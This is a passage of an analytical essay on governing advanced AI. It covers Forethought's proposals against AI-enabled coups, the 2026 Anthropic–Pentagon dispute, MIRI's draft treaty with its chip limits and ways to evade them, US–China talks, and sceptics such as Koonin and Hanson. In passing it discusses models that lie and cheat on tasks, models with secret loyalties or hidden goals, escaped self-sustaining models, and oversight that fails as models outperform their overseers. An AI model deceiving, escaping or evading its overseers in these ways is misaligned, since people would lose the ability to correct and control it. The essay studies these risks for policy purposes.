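Forethought recommends that governments adopt rules against using official AI for party advantage and limit how many autonomous weapons one person can command. Orders could go through human officers who each control a small group of weapons, or could require approval from several people. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Such limits would be safer in legislation than in a policy that the president can change, because a president who wanted more power would have little reason to accept them.

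Buying from several suppliers spreads control only if their AI also comes from different developers. If every drone maker uses the same company's AI to design its products, that company might be able to compromise them all. Davidson suggests having one company's AI control a robot and another company's AI able to shut it down. The ability to intervene matters because, as in an ordinary coup, 10% of an automated army might win if the other 90% did nothing.

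Whistleblowers need secure ways to report a plot and legal protection from retaliation. They also need to still be involved in the work, so Forethought wants human employees to keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. It also wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders if anyone asks them for help with a coup.

### Slower routes through wealth and information

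A small group could also gain control without a coup. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which wins three of the nine seats on a council that runs all US AI development. Apex provides the council's AI advisers and security systems. By 2032, AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's economic models predict disaster. Most citizens use AI advisers made by the two companies, and these advisers tell them that the merger is in the national interest. By 2035, the executives have enough influence that they don't need to seize control of the council openly, though they could.

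Tax revenue from AI companies frees the government from depending on ordinary workers. Forethought compares the loss of that dependence to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals often become less accountable to their citizens. Audits and security against insiders would do little to prevent this, since people can become extremely rich without tampering with a model. Keeping AI development spread over several companies and countries would help more, but several rich companies could still leave most citizens without economic leverage. Taxes on AI profits or broad public ownership might replace lost income, although citizens would then depend on the government to keep paying them.

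Forethought's measures are better suited to preventing the control of information. Forethought wants models to be truthful and to have no instructions to influence people without their knowledge. It also wants users to be able to read the rules that govern a model, and auditors could check whether the model follows them. Independent advisers would also have helped the president in the Apex story, who could have asked a system that neither company built.

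### The Pentagon dispute over who sets the limits

Forethought thinks contracts between AI companies and governments are an especially promising way to distribute influence, partly because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested how much protection this limit provides.

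Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, but Anthropic refused on February 26.

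The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Hegseth then publicly directed the department, on February 27, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for risks such as spying or sabotage. In March, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department also required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which seems inconsistent with calling the product dangerous.

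NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The disagreement is mainly about who decides. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, objects to a supplier having "a private veto over lawful operations" and wants officials who answer to the public to set the terms of war. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

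Hegseth had made his two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite results, though their rulings do not legally conflict. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

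Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So far, Anthropic has kept its limits but lost its place as a military supplier, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government can turn to a company that insists on fewer limits. Having several suppliers helps guard against secret loyalties, but it also makes switching easier unless they all insist on the same limits. However, the San Francisco court stopped the government from extending the punishment far beyond military contracts.

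The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for model constitutions. The majority worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. But a model that refuses to take part in a coup must sometimes disobey its user, and the military has to trust that it will do so only when it should. If the department is allowed to exclude suppliers over such worries, it could end up buying only the most obedient systems.

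AFPI's complaint has some merit, because a company that could overrule an elected government on military matters would itself hold a worrying amount of power. Limits set by Congress would avoid this. They would bind the department and all its suppliers, and neither a defense secretary nor a chief executive could change them alone.

### Could the checks survive?

Forethought and 80,000 Hours both accept that someone close to seizing power will try to remove whatever stands in the way. Forethought replies that many of its checks involve several parties, some of whom would resist removing a check because they would lose influence. Measures that add little burden are also harder to abolish with the excuse that they slow work down. And since today's leaders don't know who will get the chance to seize power, most of them have a selfish reason to support checks that bind everyone.

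The Pentagon dispute is a reason not to rely too much on the first of these replies. The department needed only weeks to drop a supplier whose limits it disliked, and other companies' interests didn't prevent it. Forethought argues more convincingly that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A chief executive who has never had sole use of an unrestricted model may never form a plan to exploit one. Even a removable check can be enough to stop people like that. A determined leader would have to remove several checks, which takes time and gives others some warning, though a war or another emergency could make removing them look reasonable.

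This defence depends on courts, legislators and companies already having some independent power. Forethought designed its measures for democracies. In countries such as China and Russia, Davidson says, the executive has already completed half or more of the steps, and preventing an AI-enabled coup there sometimes feels "a bit hopeless" to him. Refusing to sell such countries advanced AI might only delay the problem, since he expects China to develop its own.

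Publishing coup scenarios might also inspire someone to attempt one. This is a reasonable worry about detailed instructions for hiding a loyalty in a model, which could help a plotter as well as an auditor. It is less convincing for the general idea, because presidents and heads of AI companies have capable advisers and can work out for themselves that a loyal robot army would be useful. Legislators and military buyers, however, may not guard against a danger they have never considered. Public awareness could also make a coup harder in the way Singh's theory suggests, because soldiers and officials who expect others to resist are less likely to cooperate. Still, 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

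## The case that only an international halt or long slowdown would be enough

Spreading control of AI among many people does little good if none of them can control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and the AI Futures Project fear that nobody will be able to control superintelligence if developers build it soon. Both think researchers need many years to learn how to align it. Since no country is far enough ahead to spend those years on alignment without being overtaken, both want the United States to reach an agreement with China.

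MIRI and the AI Futures Project differ over what the agreement should do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI would therefore stop work on more capable general-purpose AI until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project would let the work continue slowly. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) explains that companies in several countries would keep developing AI under this plan and would disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

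The choice between the two plans depends partly on how long a treaty would last. The AI Futures Project thinks that a full halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. It also expects slow progress to give safety researchers better systems to work with. MIRI's researchers reply that even slow progress might go too far, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities.

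### Why alignment might take many years

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's reasoning along with the full draft treaty. A model's behaviour depends on as many as trillions of weights. An automated training process sets these weights, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Nobody can be certain how the model would act in situations unlike its training, either. Models still lie to users and cheat on tasks, though developers have tried hard to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

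This is good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weak evidence about how long better ones would take to develop. Scher and colleagues accept that experts disagree about how hard the problem is. They think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short. They want an agreement that can last for decades because governments could end it early if the problem turned out to be easier than feared.

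Frontier companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues see two problems with this. The first is that early systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The second is that people would have to decide whether to trust alignment research by a system whose own alignment is in doubt. Progress on the second problem seems harder to measure, since a persuasive but wrong answer could look like success.

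One can support MIRI's proposal without being certain of doom. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei himself once put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Scher and colleagues argue that no government would accept such odds from nuclear power. That is a strong reason to make large sacrifices for safety. Whether a halt is the best option depends on how much of the risk it would remove and how likely it is to fail.

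### Where the disagreement with Amodei lies

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Both could be right. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% in two years would be a great reduction, but few people would call a 5% risk "very small".

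They also disagree about how much time the United States can gain without China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Slowing down instead of pausing would not gain more time. Suppose China is six months behind and keeps working at the present American pace. If American companies stop, China catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, China needs twelve months, but the Americans do six months' work in that time. Either way, American companies end up six months behind their original schedule.

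The result changes if the United States can also slow China down. Let L be the lead in months, r the American pace and s the Chinese pace, both as fractions of the present American pace. As long as r is less than s, the delay that the United States can afford before China catches up is:

Delay = L × (1 − r) / (s − r)

If export controls halved China's pace (s = 0.5), a complete American stop would gain twelve months, and working at quarter speed would gain eighteen. If the United States worked at half speed, China would never catch up. So Amodei's year or two is achievable without a deal if the controls work very well. Lifland wants many years, and the controls would have to keep working that well for as long as the slowdown lasted. They would also give no protection against other countries.

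Amodei also rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but under a verified agreement, none of the parties would build it. Lifland shares some of this worry, but he would still pause American AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations then failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China. A unilateral pause is risky because it uses up the American lead during negotiations, which can be long. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years to negotiate.

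People also disagree about how much would be lost by waiting. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo benefits. It would let people keep using existing models and would allow specialised systems for medicine and science, but these might achieve much less than a more capable general model. Less would be lost under Plan A. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that economic output might double every year even during the slowdown, though that figure is very speculative.

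Amodei's remaining objection is that a pause is infeasible. MIRI replies that political will often looks absent until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. Some treaties did come about this way, but that is no reason to expect one here. A better reply is that the third step of Amodei's own September plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, would need much of the same machinery as a pause, because any government that wants to confirm that a rival has slowed down must be able to see how the rival is using its chips.

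### What the draft agreement would require

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would begin with the United States and China, then bring in as many other countries as possible. A halt by those two alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Under the proposal, the rules for a training run would depend on how many computing operations it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
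|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run and can monitor it |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the maximum. Anthropic's proposed testing law would apply only to models trained with at least ten times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same computing power.

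To enforce the limits, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows why a cluster of that size could remain outside. If each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, 16 of them perform 8 × 10^15. They would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach the ban:

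10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about 4 years

Finding existing chips would be harder than tracking new ones. Governments would have to look for them using sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and tips from whistleblowers. But new chips come from a very narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could watch the factories and follow each chip to an approved data centre.

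Inspectors at the data centres would then have to tell training apart from ordinary use. They might limit connection speeds between chips, since large training runs need chips to exchange data quickly. A data centre would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. For a training run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over its code and data for supervised inspection, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run.

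The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms could produce a dangerous model within the limits. Governments would ban or control work on more efficient general-purpose training, better AI chips, and training a model across scattered computers. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative to this one. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, few enough for officials to interview. As a precedent for giving researchers other work, they cite an international centre that funded peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War.

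A country that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice, and the accused country would have five days to answer an inquiry. Penalties would start with closer monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would permit narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

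Enforcement looks weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would run the governing council by unanimous consent, and the council approves short-notice inspections, so it seems that either could block an inspection of itself. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and its ability to withdraw from the agreement. The threat of an attack might deter a small country but is hard to believe between two nuclear powers. The inspection powers could also help an authoritarian government at home, though Scher and colleagues think an unregulated race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

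### Why training is easier to control than use

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. His paper is a detailed account of how the plan could fail, though not an independent one, since he works at MIRI and helped write the agreement.

Suppose a government hides 1,000 chips. That is far too few to train a frontier model in the usual way, but if each copy of a finished model needs eight chips, the government can run 125 copies. Even a cluster of 16 chips, small enough to escape monitoring, could run two copies.

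Deleting a dangerous model would not be enough, because copies could remain. Developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove to a rival government that no copy is left. Barnett concludes that governments need to stop developers from training such a model. Once one existed, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips indefinitely.

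Models that can do AI research would also make an agreement harder to verify. They could discover better algorithms without a large training run for inspectors to notice, and interviews with human researchers would miss their work. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before such systems existed. Today's models still cannot build their successors without people, according to Amodei, but they already speed up AI research, so the agreement would now have much less margin for error than when MIRI published it.

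### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they later wanted to. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments cannot find existing chips; they cannot track new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
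| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods, or running models for longer, make large training runs less important | Developers train across many small clusters; research limits fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can survive without human help gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

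Three of the four reversible developments are political, and all five of the nearly irreversible ones are technical. If Barnett is right, governments that refuse inspections today could change their minds in 2028, but by then inspectors might have nothing left to control. This is the best argument for preparing early, even for people who doubt that a halt is necessary.

The developments also make each other worse. The 16-chip cluster needs four years to reach the banned level, but a hundred such clusters working together perfectly would need about two weeks, and none of them would be large enough to require monitoring. Real networks are much less efficient, but companies and smaller groups are publishing research that improves them. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more people.

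Some of the nearly irreversible developments have already begun. Algorithms improve every year, and companies raise performance by running models for longer. Barnett admits that nobody knows how much of this would be too much, or how to recognise a point of no return before passing it. His ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Even when a development is "almost impossible to reverse", not every small step is fatal. Governments can lower a limit on training compute as algorithms improve, until the limit is so low that it covers ordinary computers.

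The agreement could probably stop a company from secretly training a frontier model in a commercial data centre, because there are few such sites and they are large and use a lot of electricity. A military programme would be much harder to detect. States may refuse to let foreign inspectors into secret sites, whether or not those sites contain AI chips. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep mistrust. But AI chips, unlike missiles, have many uses, and their owners would want to keep using them. If monitoring could not be trusted, the fallback would be to switch the chips off and let rivals verify this, which would also mean losing the benefits of existing AI.

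Barnett's recommendations would be far less disruptive than a halt. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, fund better monitoring tools, and learn what AI companies' most advanced systems can do. The United States and China could also tell each other about their major data centres. All of these steps would be useful for both Amodei's plan and MIRI's.

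### Chips, smuggling and copied models

Export controls are meant to preserve the American lead, but they also affect whether a later agreement could work. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three export control bills in his November essay (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Anthropic has also argued that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 if governments tighten the controls now, but that China could be competitive near the frontier if they do not.

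The United States allows China to buy NVIDIA's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

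Stopping chip smuggling helps both to preserve a lead over China and to verify a future agreement. Smuggled chips add to China's computing power now and, without official records, would be hard for inspectors to find later. Other controls may help preserve the lead but make an agreement harder to verify. If China responds by building its own chip industry, inspectors will have more factories to watch, in a country that has less reason to admit them. Barnett would encourage small buyers to rent computing power remotely, because the chips then stay in large data centres that governments can track. Cutting off Chinese customers from this option gives them a reason to obtain their own chips.

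Chip controls do not stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted a US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

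The value of an American pause depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, which helps a developer catch up but is much less help in moving ahead. Companies that rely on it only a little would soon overtake the paused American frontier. If they rely on it heavily, their progress would slow as they drew level, and the pause could last longer than six months.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. In early December the best of them was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If open-weight models stay this close behind, a dangerous capability that first appears inside an American company could be available to everyone within a year. An agreement would have to come before an open-weight model with that capability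 was released, because no government could recall the copies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials met again in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged them to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it expected no treaty. During the visit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

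The visit did produce a short written commitment. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which lists AI seventh. The countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is almost identical, but it uses the administration's term "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November".

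Neither text defines an incident, requires a government to report one, or mentions training limits, chips or inspections. The channel could still be valuable if, for example, an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, because officials could explain that the attack was not deliberate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

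The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

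Bessent's descriptions leave room for disagreement. He first spoke of "any military decisions", and then said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under the second version, a person could launch an operation and leave AI to choose every target. Either country would also find it difficult to check whether a person in the other's command centre was making decisions or merely approving the software's proposals.

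MIRI proposes steps by which the two countries might work up to a treaty. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking chips at home. Senior officials would then set up secure channels, exchange information about their most powerful systems, and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them only after these steps.

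The incident channel is a small part of that second stage. The published commitments don't include chip tracking or advance warning, which would prepare for verification. Bessent still describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi still have tariff cuts to settle when they meet again, which is due to happen at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

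## The case that governance will fail or do harm

The Trump–Xi talks produced modest results, about what sceptics of AI governance would expect. Some sceptics take the dangers seriously but think laws and treaties can't contain them. Others think strong regulation is unnecessary, or would do more harm than the AI it restricts. People often combine these views, but they are in tension. A regulator too weak to find a secret training run probably couldn't take over the world's computers, though a government that is weak abroad could still oppress its own citizens.

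### Koonin's three constraints

Governments already regulate the use of AI in areas such as hiring and medicine. But in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, argues that three constraints prevent them from controlling the development of more capable models worldwide.

One problem is verification. Koonin thinks AI development leaves none of the traces that can expose nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials, which satellites and inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government might reveal its programme by vaccinating its own population. Koonin argues that data centres that train AI, by contrast, resemble those that do other work, that the methods are public, and that anyone with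 a model's weights can copy them in seconds. He writes that nobody could tell the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips from weather forecasting, and that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory.

A rough calculation supports the claim about rented chips better than the one about bedrooms. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If the developer uses 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

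6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 H100s would need nearly five months. A small company could afford to rent them, but the cloud provider would know who the customer was. Koonin's argument is therefore strongest against remote observers. Inspectors inside the building could examine network traffic and customer records, and the narrow supply chain for chips would help them find the building. A trial could test whether inspectors can reliably spot training runs that a data centre's owner is trying to disguise. If they can, this constraint would matter much less.

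National self-interest also limits AI governance. Koonin points to the climate agreements, whose signatories repeatedly missed or revised their targets once the costs became clear. He expects AI agreements to fare worse, because a country that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats loses military power as well as money. Authoritarian societies could choose to ignore limits that open societies would visibly follow.

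But the climate comparison is imperfect, because a country that cuts emissions shares most of the benefit with others, whereas a country that built a misaligned superintelligence would probably be among its victims. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back. That offers little protection against power concentration, since a leader who hopes to rule through AI expects to gain from it. So far, the United States and China have behaved as Koonin would predict, agreeing to an incident channel that requires them to give up almost nothing. If either gave foreign inspectors continuing access to its largest data centres, that would suggest he is too pessimistic.

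The last constraint is that AI is useful. Under nuclear restraint, most countries gave up a bomb they didn't have, whereas restraining AI means giving up better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. Koonin doubts that any government could resist doctors, farmers and software developers for long. He assumes that people would soon feel the loss, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that organisations take decades to make full use of a new technology. If so, most users would lose little from a delay of a year or two in new models, because they would still be learning to use the old ones. A halt lasting decades would be much harder to sustain. Koonin's prediction would be wrong if voters kept supporting a strict limit after they could see what they were giving up.

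Koonin still wants some governance. He would have frontier companies report capabilities, safety tests and incidents to a government body that could demand fixes, and he favours narrow international agreements, such as one against AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants public money for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models and could make oversight easier. But he opposes making companies get approval before they release models, and he wants the United States to stay ahead. Experts who take the dangers equally seriously disagree with him. In a companion paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson calls for a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

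Koonin's constraints apply to worldwide control, so they are much less of an obstacle to preventing a coup in one country. Anyone planning an AI-enabled coup in the United States would probably rely on data centres, employees and weapons that American law already covers. Congress doesn't need China's cooperation to limit how many autonomous weapons one person can command.

### Too early, then too late

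David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could easily change how it develops, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. When other harms became obvious, cities had already been built around the car.

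Early rules can also target the wrong thing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software. The government also proposed back doors so that it could read private messages, because it feared that criminals would communicate where the police could not monitor them. Court rulings and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

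The Collingridge dilemma defeats governance only if a technology becomes too entrenched to change before regulators understand it well enough to act, and sometimes they can act in time. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers. These stop trading when prices move too fast, and they did not require abolishing automated trading. Collingridge himself recommended keeping technologies flexible so that mistakes are easy to correct. For AI, that could mean recording where chips are, requiring companies to report incidents, and writing thresholds that an agency can change without a new law.

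AI may still be an unusually bad case because the first unmistakable evidence of a takeover might be the takeover itself. How long governments have to act effectively depends on how quickly capabilities grow. If a government forced a major change to a widely used AI system after a serious incident, without great disruption, that would show there was still time to act.

### Overseers who fall behind

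Most plans for regulating AI assume that somebody can judge what a model is doing. Models' mistakes and deceptions become harder to spot as models outperform their overseers at more tasks, so oversight might weaken while the danger grows.

Developers hope to have AI systems they trust supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), treating oversight as a contest between a weaker player and a stronger one. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead gives the better player an expected score of about 91%. When the supervised system was 400 points stronger, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate but only 10% when the overseer had to find a back door in code. Success rates fell further as the gap widened. These were simple games, so the decline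 matters more than the exact figures.

Overseers often have advantages over the model, whereas the argument assumes that the two compete on roughly equal terms. Overseers can look inside the model, run it thousands of times in simulated situations, and limit what it can access. Banks don't need auditors who are cleverer than every trader, partly because a large payment needs a second person's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones. Still, limits on access make a model less useful, and developers under pressure may relax them.

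Researchers could test whether oversight weakens as models become more capable. They would plant hidden goals in each new generation of models and give similar audit teams a fixed budget, including the latest AI tools, to find those goals. If the teams kept finding them as often as before, the claim that oversight weakens would look wrong.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Even rules that work today depend on a government that wants to keep them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or a rebellion by AI. Companies and governments would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind. Governments would come to depend on revenue from AI instead of from wages, and would need fewer soldiers and officials. They would then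 have less reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

The changes would reinforce each other. Companies that earned more from AI could press for laws that favoured it, and people who took their news and advice from AI might see less reason to object. Forethought makes a similar point in its comparison with oil-rich governments, but here the outcome doesn't depend on anyone wanting it. This is a problem for governance because a state that has stopped serving its citizens is unlikely to protect the rules meant to keep it serving them.

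Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments serve people largely because they depend on them, and that laws and habits alone would not be enough. The evidence is mixed. Norway is a stable democracy despite its large oil and gas income, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs most of its citizens to work. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, because they no longer work but their votes make governments reluctant to cut pensions. No modern state has yet tried to do without the work of most of its people.

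If the argument is right, it is a reason to act early, while citizens can still use their leverage to secure voting rights, independent courts and a share in the ownership of AI. If a country took most of its revenue from AI for decades and its governments still lost elections and obeyed the courts, that would be strong evidence that dependence matters less than Kulveit and colleagues believe.

### Hanson's objection to a pause

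The economist Robin Hanson worries more about a state that can't stop regulating than about one that loses interest in regulation. He thinks "pause" is a misleading name for what its supporters want, because researchers don't seem close to dramatically improving control of AI. If the rules last as long as regulators remain worried, they could last a very long time.

Rules for AI systems of a given ability would soon have to cover many more firms and countries, because those systems are quickly getting cheaper. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the rate could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. At the central rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years, compared with $37 at the slow rate and about 4 cents at the fast one. No clear line separates AI from other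 software, so Hanson fears that regulators would end up controlling most computing and would need something close to a world government to do it.

These figures describe the cost of using AI, not of training a new frontier model. A halt would also restrict some of the research that makes AI cheaper, so the cost should fall more slowly. But Hanson is right that a long halt would probably have to get stricter as algorithms improved.

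Regulators sometimes give up powers, as they did with encryption. Hanson's main example of the opposite is nuclear energy, which he thinks could have become vastly larger. The United States still has more than 90 reactors, so opponents didn't stop it completely. A frontier AI law that still covered only a handful of developers after several years of falling costs would count against his prediction.

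Hanson also objects that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, so preventing powerful AI would prevent much of the learning about how to control it. This is a better argument against MIRI's halt than against the AI Futures Project's slowdown. Extra time could help even without new ideas, because hurried developers can neglect precautions they already know about.

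Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem could justify risky and damaging remedies, so his case depends on how likely a takeover is. He calls the killing of humans by their AI descendants "hardly something to expect", but he has explained that expecting something means giving it a chance of more than 50%. Governments regulate against risks much smaller than 50%. If the chance were 10%, whether to pause would depend on how much a pause reduced the risk and how much harm the regulators did.

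### Whether governments handle the risk worse than firms

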